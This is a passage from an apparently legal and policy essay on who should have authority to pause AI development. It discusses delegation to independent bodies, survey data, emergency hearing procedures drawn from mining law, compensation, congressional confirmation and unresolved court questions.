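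But stopping an industry is also a political choice, and evaluators have no more authority than the scientific panels to make it for everyone else. Roberts defended the president's power to fire officials, writing that it keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Slaughter had argued that it was vital to preserve her agency's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Roberts's argument is weaker for a decision made over a weekend on secret evidence, because voters choose a president only once every four years, on many issues, and can't judge an unpublished order.

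In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should delegate to an independent body only if they can state a clear goal, the public broadly agrees on it, and the body won't have to make large choices about values or about who gains and loses. By this test, an independent body could decide whether a model broke into three of ten networks, but not whether an 18% chance of danger justifies losing ground to China. This supports the earlier arrangement in which politicians set a threshold and experts apply it. Experts could also start a short pause, but elected politicians should take responsibility for a long one.

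*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. People who agree about the speed may disagree about who should control it, so this result doesn't show that the public would support a pause authority. If 60% of the people who said "too fast" trusted a federal agency to order a pause and no one else did, the agency would have the support of 38% of the public. A more useful survey would describe a specific body, its powers and the likely drawbacks of a pause, and randomly vary which body each respondent is asked about. Even if a large majority supported one design, a particular order could still be unlawful or unfair.

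### Fair procedure within days

| Safeguard | Usual form | Emergency form |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Weeks of warning | A written order the same day, naming the suspected fault |
| Hearing | Before the order | Within five days after it |
| Appeal | Months in court | An urgent motion, with the pause in force meanwhile |
| Expiry | Often none | 30 days, unless a court extends it |
| Legislative confirmation | A vote beforehand | A vote to continue beyond 90 days |

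American law already has a version of the first four. Under a 1977 law on strip mining, an inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must order mining to stop immediately. The owner can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days, and the order lapses after 30 days unless officials have held a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in 1981, reasoning that a prompt hearing afterwards can be enough when waiting for one would be dangerous.

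That precedent fits A much better than B. The inspector has seen a danger at the mine, while B would have to stop because of what A's model did. B should therefore get the first hearing and be able to argue for a narrower order, such as one that halts similar tests but not training.

A paused developer might also demand compensation. The German government paid billions over its nuclear phase-out, but American courts are less generous. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to payment. B might therefore have to rely on something like the industry-wide fund suggested earlier.

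Legislative confirmation is the hardest safeguard to include. Congress can't let one chamber cancel an agency's order, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a veto bypasses the president. It could instead make every pause end after 90 days unless both chambers and the president extend it. But 41 senators can usually block a bill, so a minority could end a pause while the danger remained. To prevent this, the law should guarantee a quick vote by simple majority, as Congress has done for trade agreements. The president could still veto the extension, which is hard to avoid if elected officials are to decide on long pauses.

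### What would settle the legal questions

A ruling in *Buist* might decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, but probably not whether a contract to pause after a failed test is lawful, since the companies haven't signed one. Developers could learn more by sending the Justice Department a draft contract and asking whether it would sue, though only a statute could protect them from lawsuits by anyone else.

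The next evidence on private bodies should come from Alpine's appeal, if it goes ahead. If Howell's ruling is upheld, that would strengthen the legal case for a supervised standards body in Washington's federal courts, though courts elsewhere could disagree until the Supreme Court took a case. For agencies, the most important question *Slaughter* leaves open is whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. If he can, he could remove the person who runs the tests as well as the people who vote on the results.

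Nobody can be sure how far the Defense Production Act reaches until a president uses it to order AI developers to pause and one of them sues. Congress could settle the question sooner by amending the act to allow or forbid such an order. The right to a hearing for a developer stopped because of a rival's model is harder to settle in advance. The owners of the five reactors shut down in 1979 aren't known to have challenged their orders, so the first AI developer in that position may have to bring the test case.
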